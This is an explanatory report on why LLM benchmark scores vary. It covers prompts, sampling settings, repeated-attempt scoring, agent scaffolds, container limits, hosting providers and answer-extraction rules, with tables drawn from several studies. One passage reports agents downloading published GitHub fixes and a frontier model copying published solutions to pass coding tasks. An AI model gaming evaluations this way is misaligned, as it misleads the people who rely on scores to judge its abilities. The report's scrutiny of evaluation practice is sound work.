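In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) had tested the same questions on two models without a reasoning mode, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They asked each model every question 100 times under each of four prompts. When they removed the instruction about answer format, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 points. The share that it got right at least 51 times fell by only 1.5 points, which was not significant. The format instruction therefore affected GPT-4o's consistency much more than its most common answers.

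Replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" made no significant difference to GPT-4o's overall score. The polite version raised the success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another, but the effects on individual questions nearly cancelled out over the 198 questions.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

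The case that prompt sensitivity is largely a scoring artefact comes from Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, they scored the open-weight models first by the probability of each option and then by having a judge model read the written answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over twelve templates. It is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

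One study computed rank correlations between prompt templates to test whether the template changed the ranking of models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation was 0.30 when answers were scored by option probabilities and 0.92 when they were scored by the judge. On MATH, it was 0.96 with both the judge and the ordinary scoring software, which could already recognise equivalent expressions.

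The result for GPQA-Diamond is weaker. The paper's table gives an average correlation of 0.15 with option probabilities and 0.90 with the judge, but the 0.90 includes three stronger commercial models that the 0.15 does not. For the same four models, using the judge raises the correlation only to 0.50. Adding clearly better models makes any ranking look more stable, even though the order of close competitors can still depend on the template.

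A model scored by option probabilities never writes an answer, so it can't work through the question first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting it write, rather than from the change in marking. Human markers checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions and found that all twelve templates led to the same verdict on only 52% of them. Because people read the answers, the marking can't explain why the verdict varied on the other 48%. As with GPT-4o, the changes on individual questions mostly cancelled out in the average.

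*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the text of several benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and found that newer models are still sensitive to some changes. The figures below show how many percentage points scores fell from the clean text to the worst alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
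|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Apart from GPT-5's, the drops from paraphrasing are tiny, which agrees with Hua and colleagues. Typos and spacing errors lower every model's score by 6 to 10 points. These errors matter when customers type in a hurry, but they seldom explain a gap between two published scores, since most evaluators use the same clean questions. The second column, which covers line breaks, spaces and quotation marks around the prompt, is more relevant to published scores because two harnesses could easily differ in these. Both commercial models lose less than two points, but the Llama models lose a great deal. All the drops are somewhat too high, because each is the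 worst result of several single runs and so partly reflects chance.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changes the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Any change of order counts, including a swap between two models that were practically tied. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks and line breaks.

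Their other measure splits the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]) + \mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]$$

$Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question, and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The first term is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second is large when the model gets the same question right with some versions and wrong with others. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right with half of the versions. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second term is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the prompt accounts for about 24% of the variance. The model could still score exactly 70% with every version if it got a different ten of the unstable questions right each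 time.

The measured share was over 25% for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open-weight ones. The share on GPQA was more than half. Romanou and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to models having nearly mastered the benchmark, but guessing seems at least as likely an explanation for models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on such hard questions. They ran each version once, so the second term includes run-to-run variation, and they describe that term as an upper bound.

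Written reasoning helped only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss from the most harmful word-level alterations from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Other recent tests found small effects from the wording of instructions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Frontier models scored between 97% and 99% with no system prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format. Scores this high leave little room for a prompt to improve them, though a bad prompt could still have lowered them. The small models showed no significant differences either, but their results varied too much to establish that the prompts were equivalent.

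*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tested 15 models with prompts that ranged from generic to specific. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 14% of the distance between the best and worst models. Some models still moved by up to seven places, because scores in the middle of the ranking were close together. Of the seven open reasoning models in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B changed places in the overall ranking when the evaluators added worked examples to a step-by-step prompt.

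For a recent model that writes its answer in full, a different but sensible instruction probably changes its average score by a few points at most. An unreported prompt can therefore explain a two-point lead but rarely a twenty-point one. Comparisons need much more caution when the models are small, the chat template is missing, or answers are scored by option probabilities.

### Temperature and random seeds

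Lowering the temperature can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the model's most likely answer is correct. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives option B a 45% chance and the other three options 30%, 15% and 10%. At temperature 0.5 the chance of B rises to 62%, and at temperature 0 the model always picks B. If B is correct, a lower temperature helps; otherwise it hurts, and at 0 the model always gets the question wrong. In a long chain of reasoning, the model samples thousands of tokens and each affects the ones after it, so evaluators have to measure the net effect.

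At temperatures above 0, the result also depends on the *random seed*, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. Many evaluators do only one run, with one seed. Temperature 0 removes the draws but does not guarantee identical answers. Meincke and colleagues used it for all their requests and still got both right and wrong answers to many questions across 100 attempts at each. Small rounding differences on the host's computers can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

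Hochlehnert and colleagues measured these effects in nine open-weight reasoning models, with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on the mathematics tests AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500. They changed one setting at a time and kept the hardware, software and token budget fixed. Over 20 seeds, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. The paper reports these figures as standard deviations, but they are more likely ranges. With 30 independent problems, the standard deviation of a single run can't exceed about 9 points, and the paper's results table lists none above 8.9 for AIME 2024.

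Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed average scores by up to 15 points. The best results came at higher temperatures, where single runs were also less stable. Changing top-p, which cuts off unlikely tokens, changed scores by up to 8 points. Switching between two harnesses with everything else fixed made no difference to one model's score and lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

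Developers had published scores for models like these under a wide range of settings. The paper lists temperatures from 0 to 0.7, token budgets from 3,000 to 32,768, and 1 to 64 runs per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore retested the models under one procedure, with ten seeds for the AIME tests. The table gives some of the results for models that other groups had made from DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B by *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards correct answers. Each ± figure is the standard deviation between seeds.

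| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the three Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, including AIME. Under the common procedure, none of the three was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR's improvement held up across benchmarks, as did much larger gains from training models on worked solutions. OpenThinker2, for example, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a difference far larger than any setting in the study produced.

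These findings come from small models on very short tests. The score of a current flagship model that gets nearly every AIME problem right can vary much less. The findings apply most directly to small open-weight models, whose developers often report gains of a few points on the same tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model and then keeping it fixed across tasks. This suits a comparison of each model's best performance. The tuning needs to use different questions from the test, because if someone tries eleven temperatures on 30 problems and publishes the best result, that score is partly due to luck.

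### Token budget and reasoning effort

A token budget lowers a score when it stops a model before it answers. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond. Almost all of those tokens are reasoning, since each answer is just one of four letters. A budget chosen for older models, which answered in a few hundred tokens, would make a reasoning model look worse than one that reasons less.

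Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the token budget for three models and found that all three were very sensitive to it, particularly on problems with long solutions. Raising the budget doesn't make every cut-off answer correct. They found that long answers were wrong more often than short ones even when the model had finished them, most clearly beyond 10,000 tokens. Suppose a model gets 80% of all questions right, but only 40% of the tenth that need the longest answers. Cutting off those answers lowers its score by 4 points, not the 8 that its overall accuracy would suggest.

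The reasoning effort setting influences how many tokens a model uses on a problem, and the token budget caps that number. More effort generally raises scores on hard problems, as it did for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0. With a tight budget, however, more effort can lower scores, because a longer attempt is more likely to reach the limit before it produces an answer. Readers therefore need to know both settings to interpret a score. Effort labels are also hard to compare across companies, because each developer defines "high" for its own product and the label doesn't correspond to a standard number of tokens.

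Low reasoning effort can also change how a model responds to prompts. *Brittlebench* tested GPT-5 in its minimal reasoning mode, which Romanou and colleagues say many evaluators use to save computing costs. The model's unusual 5.7-point loss from paraphrasing may not apply at higher settings. Some hosting services ignore the requested effort, so the model may not have used the published setting.

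### Scoring repeated attempts

When a model attempts each question several times, its score depends on what counts as success. Suppose the model answers a particular question correctly with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent. The table shows its chance of getting credit with five attempts, for one question it usually gets right and one it usually gets wrong.

| Rule | Formula | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.4$ |
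|---|---|---|---|
| One try (pass@1) | $p$ | 70% | 40% |
| At least one of five correct (pass@5) | $1-(1-p)^5$ | 99.8% | 92.2% |
| Majority correct | $\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}p^i(1-p)^{5-i}$ | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| All five correct (pass^5) | $p^5$ | 16.8% | 1.0% |

Pass@5 gives a model credit if any of five attempts is correct, but a user benefits only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Good automatic tests can do that for code. For a medical question, the user would have to know the answer already. A majority vote needs no answer key, but it helps only when the correct answer is the most common one. Evaluators often take the most frequent answer even if it has less than half of the votes, so a model can score higher than the table shows when its wrong answers are scattered.

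A model that scores 70% on a benchmark may not have $p = 0.7$ on every question. If it always gets 70% of the questions right and never gets the others, all four rules give 70%. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 therefore measures how inconsistent the model is, which an average over single tries doesn't show. Meincke and colleagues found such inconsistency in GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond. With the formatted prompt, it got about 30% of the questions right on all 100 tries, and the share it got right on a majority of tries was 17.7 points higher. They compare the 30% with the 25% expected from guessing and find that it is not significantly better. This comparison is too harsh, because a guesser would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

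Launch announcements have compared scores obtained with different prompting methods. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra made 32 attempts per question, each with written reasoning, and the majority answer was used when enough attempts agreed. GPT-4 made one attempt after seeing five worked examples. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with that five-example method, below GPT-4's 86.4%. When both models used the 32-attempt method, GPT-4 scored 87.3%, which reduced Gemini Ultra's lead from 3.6 percentage points to 2.7. Google published all four scores in its technical report.

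In February 2025, xAI's chart of AIME 2025 results showed a score for Grok 3 based on a vote over 64 attempts, but only the single-try score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. OpenAI employees objected that o3-mini was ahead when both models had one try. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those compared only OpenAI's own models.

The number of attempts alone, such as "64 samples" in a footnote, doesn't show which scoring rule an evaluator used. DeepSeek also ran its R1-Distill models 64 times on each AIME problem, but it averaged the results, which gives a more precise estimate of the single-try score without raising it.

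Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied the strict rule to tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related tasks. The best five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, and all five reached 100% when any success in four counted. When a model had to succeed consistently, across repeated runs and the related versions, the five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models within two points of each other on single tries were therefore up to twelve points apart on consistency. Across all 18 models, the strict family score was 7.6 to 80.1 points lower than the lenient one.

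Small failure rates add up quickly when every attempt must succeed. A model that fails 3% of the time, independently on each attempt, will fail at least once in 11% of groups of four attempts and 39% of groups of sixteen. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

The scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were hard for models. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, got it wrong at least once in four tries. A random sample of equally simple questions would probably produce higher scores under every rule.

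## How tools, computing resources and hosting change scores

Many current tests give the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a software project. A program called a scaffold runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model stops or reaches a limit.

### What a scaffold supplies

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe a scaffold called SWE-Agent, which has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks code for errors, and a search tool. The simpler mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Claude Code shortens the history, whereas mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt.

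A model can fail a task just because it misuses the tools. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call SWE-Agent's tools, which made the attempt fail. They also point out that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. An agent score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and changing the scaffold may raise one model's score and lower another's.

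### How far the scaffold moves scores

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI made major changes to its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date may not be comparable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test as increasingly contaminated by train-test overlap, and Epoch AI now labels the test "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

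Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, provides newer figures. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6, ranging from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. Some makers may have tuned their scaffolds for this test. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives scores for the same combinations of model and scaffold before and after the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Codex CLI is OpenAI's scaffold, and Terminus 2 is the benchmark's own.

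| Model | Scaffold | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 76.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminus 2 | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex CLI | 57.8% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% |

On version 2.1, GPT-5.4 scores 7 points higher than Opus 4.6 when each model runs in its developer's scaffold, but 9 points lower when both run in Terminus 2. The repairs also changed which of the two scaffolds gives Opus 4.6 the higher score.

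Much of the gap between the GPT models' scores with Codex CLI and with Terminus 2 comes from the time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let agents work for up to 32 times the normal limit. GPT-5.4's gap of about 20 points closed, and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus 2 had mostly made the models slower, and at the normal limit more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. The score at the normal limit is still the relevant one for a customer with a similar deadline, but it is a weaker measure of which tasks the model can solve.

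Some scaffold gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points under identical settings. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing the scaffold with that of a rerun, using seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold consistently scored highest.

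Liu and Han found large effects for particular combinations of model and scaffold. On a set of 445 other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is the limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after a cut-off response, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, an increase just short of statistical significance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks.

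A model that has memorized a published fix depends less on its tools, so Liu and Han's results on SWE-bench Verified could understate scaffold effects. However, they found differences of at most 2 points between scaffolds on a spreadsheet test, which they ran with one model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly small differences on 642 repaired tasks from a harder coding test.

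| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The first two models have little room to improve, which limits how much a scaffold could help them. Inkling has more room, and its scores differ by 7.5 points.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scaffolds often matter more than models. They split the variance of a score $B$ over models $M$ and scaffolds $H$ into three parts:

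$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}_M(\mathbb{E}_H[B]) + \mathrm{Var}_H(\mathbb{E}_M[B]) + \text{interaction}$$

The first term measures how much models differ after averaging over scaffolds, and the second measures how much scaffolds differ after averaging over models. The interaction term is large if the best scaffold depends on the model. They argue that the scaffold and interaction terms together exceed the model term when comparable frontier models are tested on long tasks. On the original SWE-bench Pro, for example, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of scaffold.

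The thesis compares models of similar ability, though, which makes the model's measured effect small, and it doesn't restrict the scaffolds in the same way. Dan and colleagues tested three models that differ more. In their data, the model explains 2.65% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, the scaffold 0.29% and the interaction between them 0.36%. Most of the rest comes from differences between tasks and between runs. The scaffold is therefore a serious concern when two models are a few points apart, but a competent scaffold is unlikely to explain a 30-point lead unless time limits or tool failures are involved.

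Poorly connected scaffolds can produce far larger gaps. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Scaffolds can also differ in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

### Tests with and without tools

Tools also matter in tests that look like ordinary question answering. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a 2026 study of engineering benchmarks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them on MatSciBench, a set of materials science problems. Such problems often require long calculations, which a model with a code interpreter can do by running a program.

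Missing tools may not explain the whole 36-point drop. *MatSciBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports 71.2% for o4-mini, but it discusses the benefit of tools only for models without a reasoning mode. If o4-mini reached 71.2% without tools, something else must have lowered the later score, perhaps the token budget or the mix of questions, since o4-mini scored only 44.4% on questions with images. Tools helped most of the models without a reasoning mode, but GPT-4.1 scored 68.5% without them and 68.4% with them.

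The 2026 study also found that changing the prompt shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising it on some types of task and lowering it on others. An average over several benchmarks could therefore hide large effects on each one.

A score obtained with internet access may partly measure how well an agent finds published answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied published solutions on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of them. The other 114 would add almost 16 percentage points to a score on the original 731-task test.

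### Memory, processors and time

Agents usually work in a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processor time. Container software reserves one amount of these resources in advance and kills the container if it reaches a second amount, which is equal or higher. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends memory and processor capacity for each task but doesn't specify how strictly an evaluator should enforce those recommendations.

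Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that when the company set both limits to the recommended amount, a brief spike in memory use was enough to kill a container, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The official leaderboard used a different hosting company, which tolerated temporary overuse, so two evaluators could both follow the recommendations and still run different tests.

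Anthropic then compared six settings, from strict limits to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It reports these results for three of them:

| Memory and processor limits | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
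| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly stopped containers from crashing. Scores barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Increasing resources further cut the crash rate by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, those attempts would explain less than half of the gain.

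Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. One task involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some language models begin by installing several large Python packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. The test therefore favours economical programming under tight limits and good use of large tools under generous ones. A buyer might care about either ability, but a single score doesn't show which one the test rewarded.

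The turning point at three times the recommended resources applies to Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. That threshold seems reasonable for moderate differences in resources, but the table shows that extreme differences can produce a gap twice as large.

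Resource limits had a smaller role in the repairs that produced Terminal-Bench 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues list three tasks where the repairs changed only time or memory limits. Success on a password-cracking task rose from 75.0% to 86.7%, and the other two gained about 2 and 3 points. Five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change across the repaired tasks.

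For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose new limits and gave every task eight hours. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, but some attempts still fail because the model exceeds its maximum output length. The maintainers also require a new major version and fresh runs after any change to an agent's resources, so readers can at least tell from the version number when two scores come from different limits.

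### The same model at different hosts

Most customers use open-weight models through a hosting company, which chooses the hardware and serving software and may compress the parameters to save memory. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis measured how much these choices affected the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It ran the AIME 2025 benchmark 32 times at each host, with high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the median scores from the first chart and from an update on 20 August.

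| Host | First chart | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Together.ai and others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, which ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at medium effort. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure matched the leading hosts. Someone who tested the model on Azure a week before the update would have published a score 13 points lower and listed the reasoning setting as "high".

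CompactifAI's 36.7% is a different case because the company sells heavily compressed versions of open-weight models, which it advertised as retaining their original accuracy. It is debatable whether a table should list such a version under the original model's name.

Epoch AI later ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond at different hosts, with four runs for each pair of model and host. Every model's scores differed between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers before the model had reached the token budget. Others enforced a lower budget than they advertised, which also cut answers short. When requests for gpt-oss went through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many hosts, Amazon's service did not receive the right reasoning effort, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. If Artificial Analysis's requests had a similar fault, that might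 also explain Amazon's score on AIME.

Some hosts also rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. If a model would get 80% of questions right but the host fails to answer 10% of them, this rule lowers its score to 72%. Epoch AI chose the rule to compare hosts, but for the model scores on its public benchmarking site, it normally repeats the test until no such errors remain. An evaluator who doesn't do this may attribute an overloaded host's errors to the model.

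The interface an evaluator uses to reach a model can also change its score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface than with its older standard one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, between its own interface and the standard format. Epoch AI also found that hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Scores from a model's first weeks, when most people compare it with its rivals, are therefore especially likely to reflect hosting faults.

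### What a published table reveals

The official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists the scaffold, the model, their makers, the date and the accuracy with a margin of error. Readers have to look elsewhere for other details.

| Detail | On the leaderboard | Other places to look |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Name only | Run logs may give the version |
| Memory, processor and time limits | No | Task files |
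| How strictly the host enforced them | No | Evaluator's own report, if it mentions them |
| Reasoning effort | No | Developer's report or run logs |
| Company that hosted the model | No | Evaluator's own report or run logs |

For official entries, the limits in the task files are a fairly reliable guide to the limits used. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, notes that submissions to version 2.0 had to keep the default time, memory, processor and storage limits. It also uses public submission logs to compare token use, running time and the share of attempts that timed out. Reasoning effort can be harder to determine, because some scaffolds set it in ways that Epoch AI says an evaluator can't always see or correct.

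Some evaluators publish much more. Dan and colleagues list the reasoning effort and scaffold beside every score and give the time limit and network rules in the text. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reserved the recommended resources and killed a container only at three times that amount. It also disclosed that it ran most models with the Terminus 2 scaffold but OpenAI's with Codex CLI. Readers can therefore see that both the model and the scaffold differ in comparisons with OpenAI's models, although they can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

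When these details are missing, scores can be hard to reconcile even if every visible setting matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 scores 70.3% on the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists the same combination at 65.6%, while a separate comparison further down the same page lists it at 70.7%. Chance may account for some of the difference, but the tables don't show whether the runs also differed in reasoning effort, hosting or the enforcement of resource limits.

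## How answers are turned into scores

Two evaluators can publish different scores for identical answers from a model because they may choose different rules for which part of each answer counts and what earns a mark. The effects of these choices are easier to isolate than those of prompts, tools or hosting, because an evaluator who has saved the answers can mark them again under another rule without rerunning the model.

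### Finding the answer in the text

For a multiple-choice question, the harness usually tries a list of search patterns in order and stops at the first match. *ABCD* (2026) describes the official code for MMLU-Pro, which searches for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If its main patterns fail, it takes the last standalone letter in that range. This fallback can misfire because "A" and "I" are also English words. For example, a response that ends "I am not sure" would be scored as choosing option I. The main pattern matched over 95% of responses from most models, but only about 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting errors such as missing spaces.

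How often pattern matching fails to find an answer depends on both the model and the test. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), it found no answer in 25.2% of Llama-3 8B's responses to GPQA and 21.2% of Apertus 70B's, but in only 3.6% of Gemma-3 27B's. On ARC-Challenge, the rate for all three was 0.1% or less. Some evaluators therefore also use a language model to extract answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five patterns and then uses GPT-4o-mini to identify the letter given in the response. It uses the pattern-matching result only if GPT-4o-mini returns nothing.

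Berriche and colleagues give an example in which the extraction rule alone determines whether a correct answer gets credit. The task was to read a description of a software vulnerability and write its CVSS vector, a standard code for its severity. Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, wrote "The final answer is:" and the correct vector, then continued with unrelated text about a course unit. Two published benchmarks include this kind of task but use different extraction rules.

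| Rule | Where it looks | Result for this response |
|---|---|---|
| AthenaBench | The final line | No answer found |
| CTI-Bench | The last vector anywhere in the response | Correct |

The rules disagreed on 96.5% of the questions for which at least one of them found a vector in Primus-Merged's response, but they never disagreed on GPT-5.4's responses. The looser rule isn't always fairer, because it can credit an answer that the model mentioned and then abandoned.

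### Comparing the probabilities of the options

Scoring by option probabilities needs no answer extraction, but adjusting for the length of the options can change which one scores highest. Suppose "argon" is one token with a log-probability of −3.0, and "nitrogen" is two tokens with a total of −3.4. Argon has the higher total, but dividing by the number of tokens gives nitrogen −1.7, so nitrogen wins. Biderman and colleagues describe a third method, which subtracts the log-probability each option has without the question. This favours options that the question makes more likely over words that are common anyway.

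In their ARC-Challenge comparison, Biderman and colleagues changed both the prompt and whether the software scored letters or answer texts. On MMLU, they changed only what the software scored and kept the same prompt, which listed the lettered options.

| Model | Text of the option | Letter of the option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 39.8% | 41.3% |
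| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59.7% | 67.1% |

Scoring the letters widens the gap between the strongest and weakest models from 32 points to 43. The two weakest models score about the same as guessing, as they did with letters on ARC-Challenge.

### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, this kind of difference caused confusion on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of open-weight models. Users noticed that LLaMA, then the top model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran three public implementations of MMLU on the same models.

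| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B was about 7 points ahead of Falcon-40B in the first two implementations and 4 points behind in the third, which the leaderboard used.

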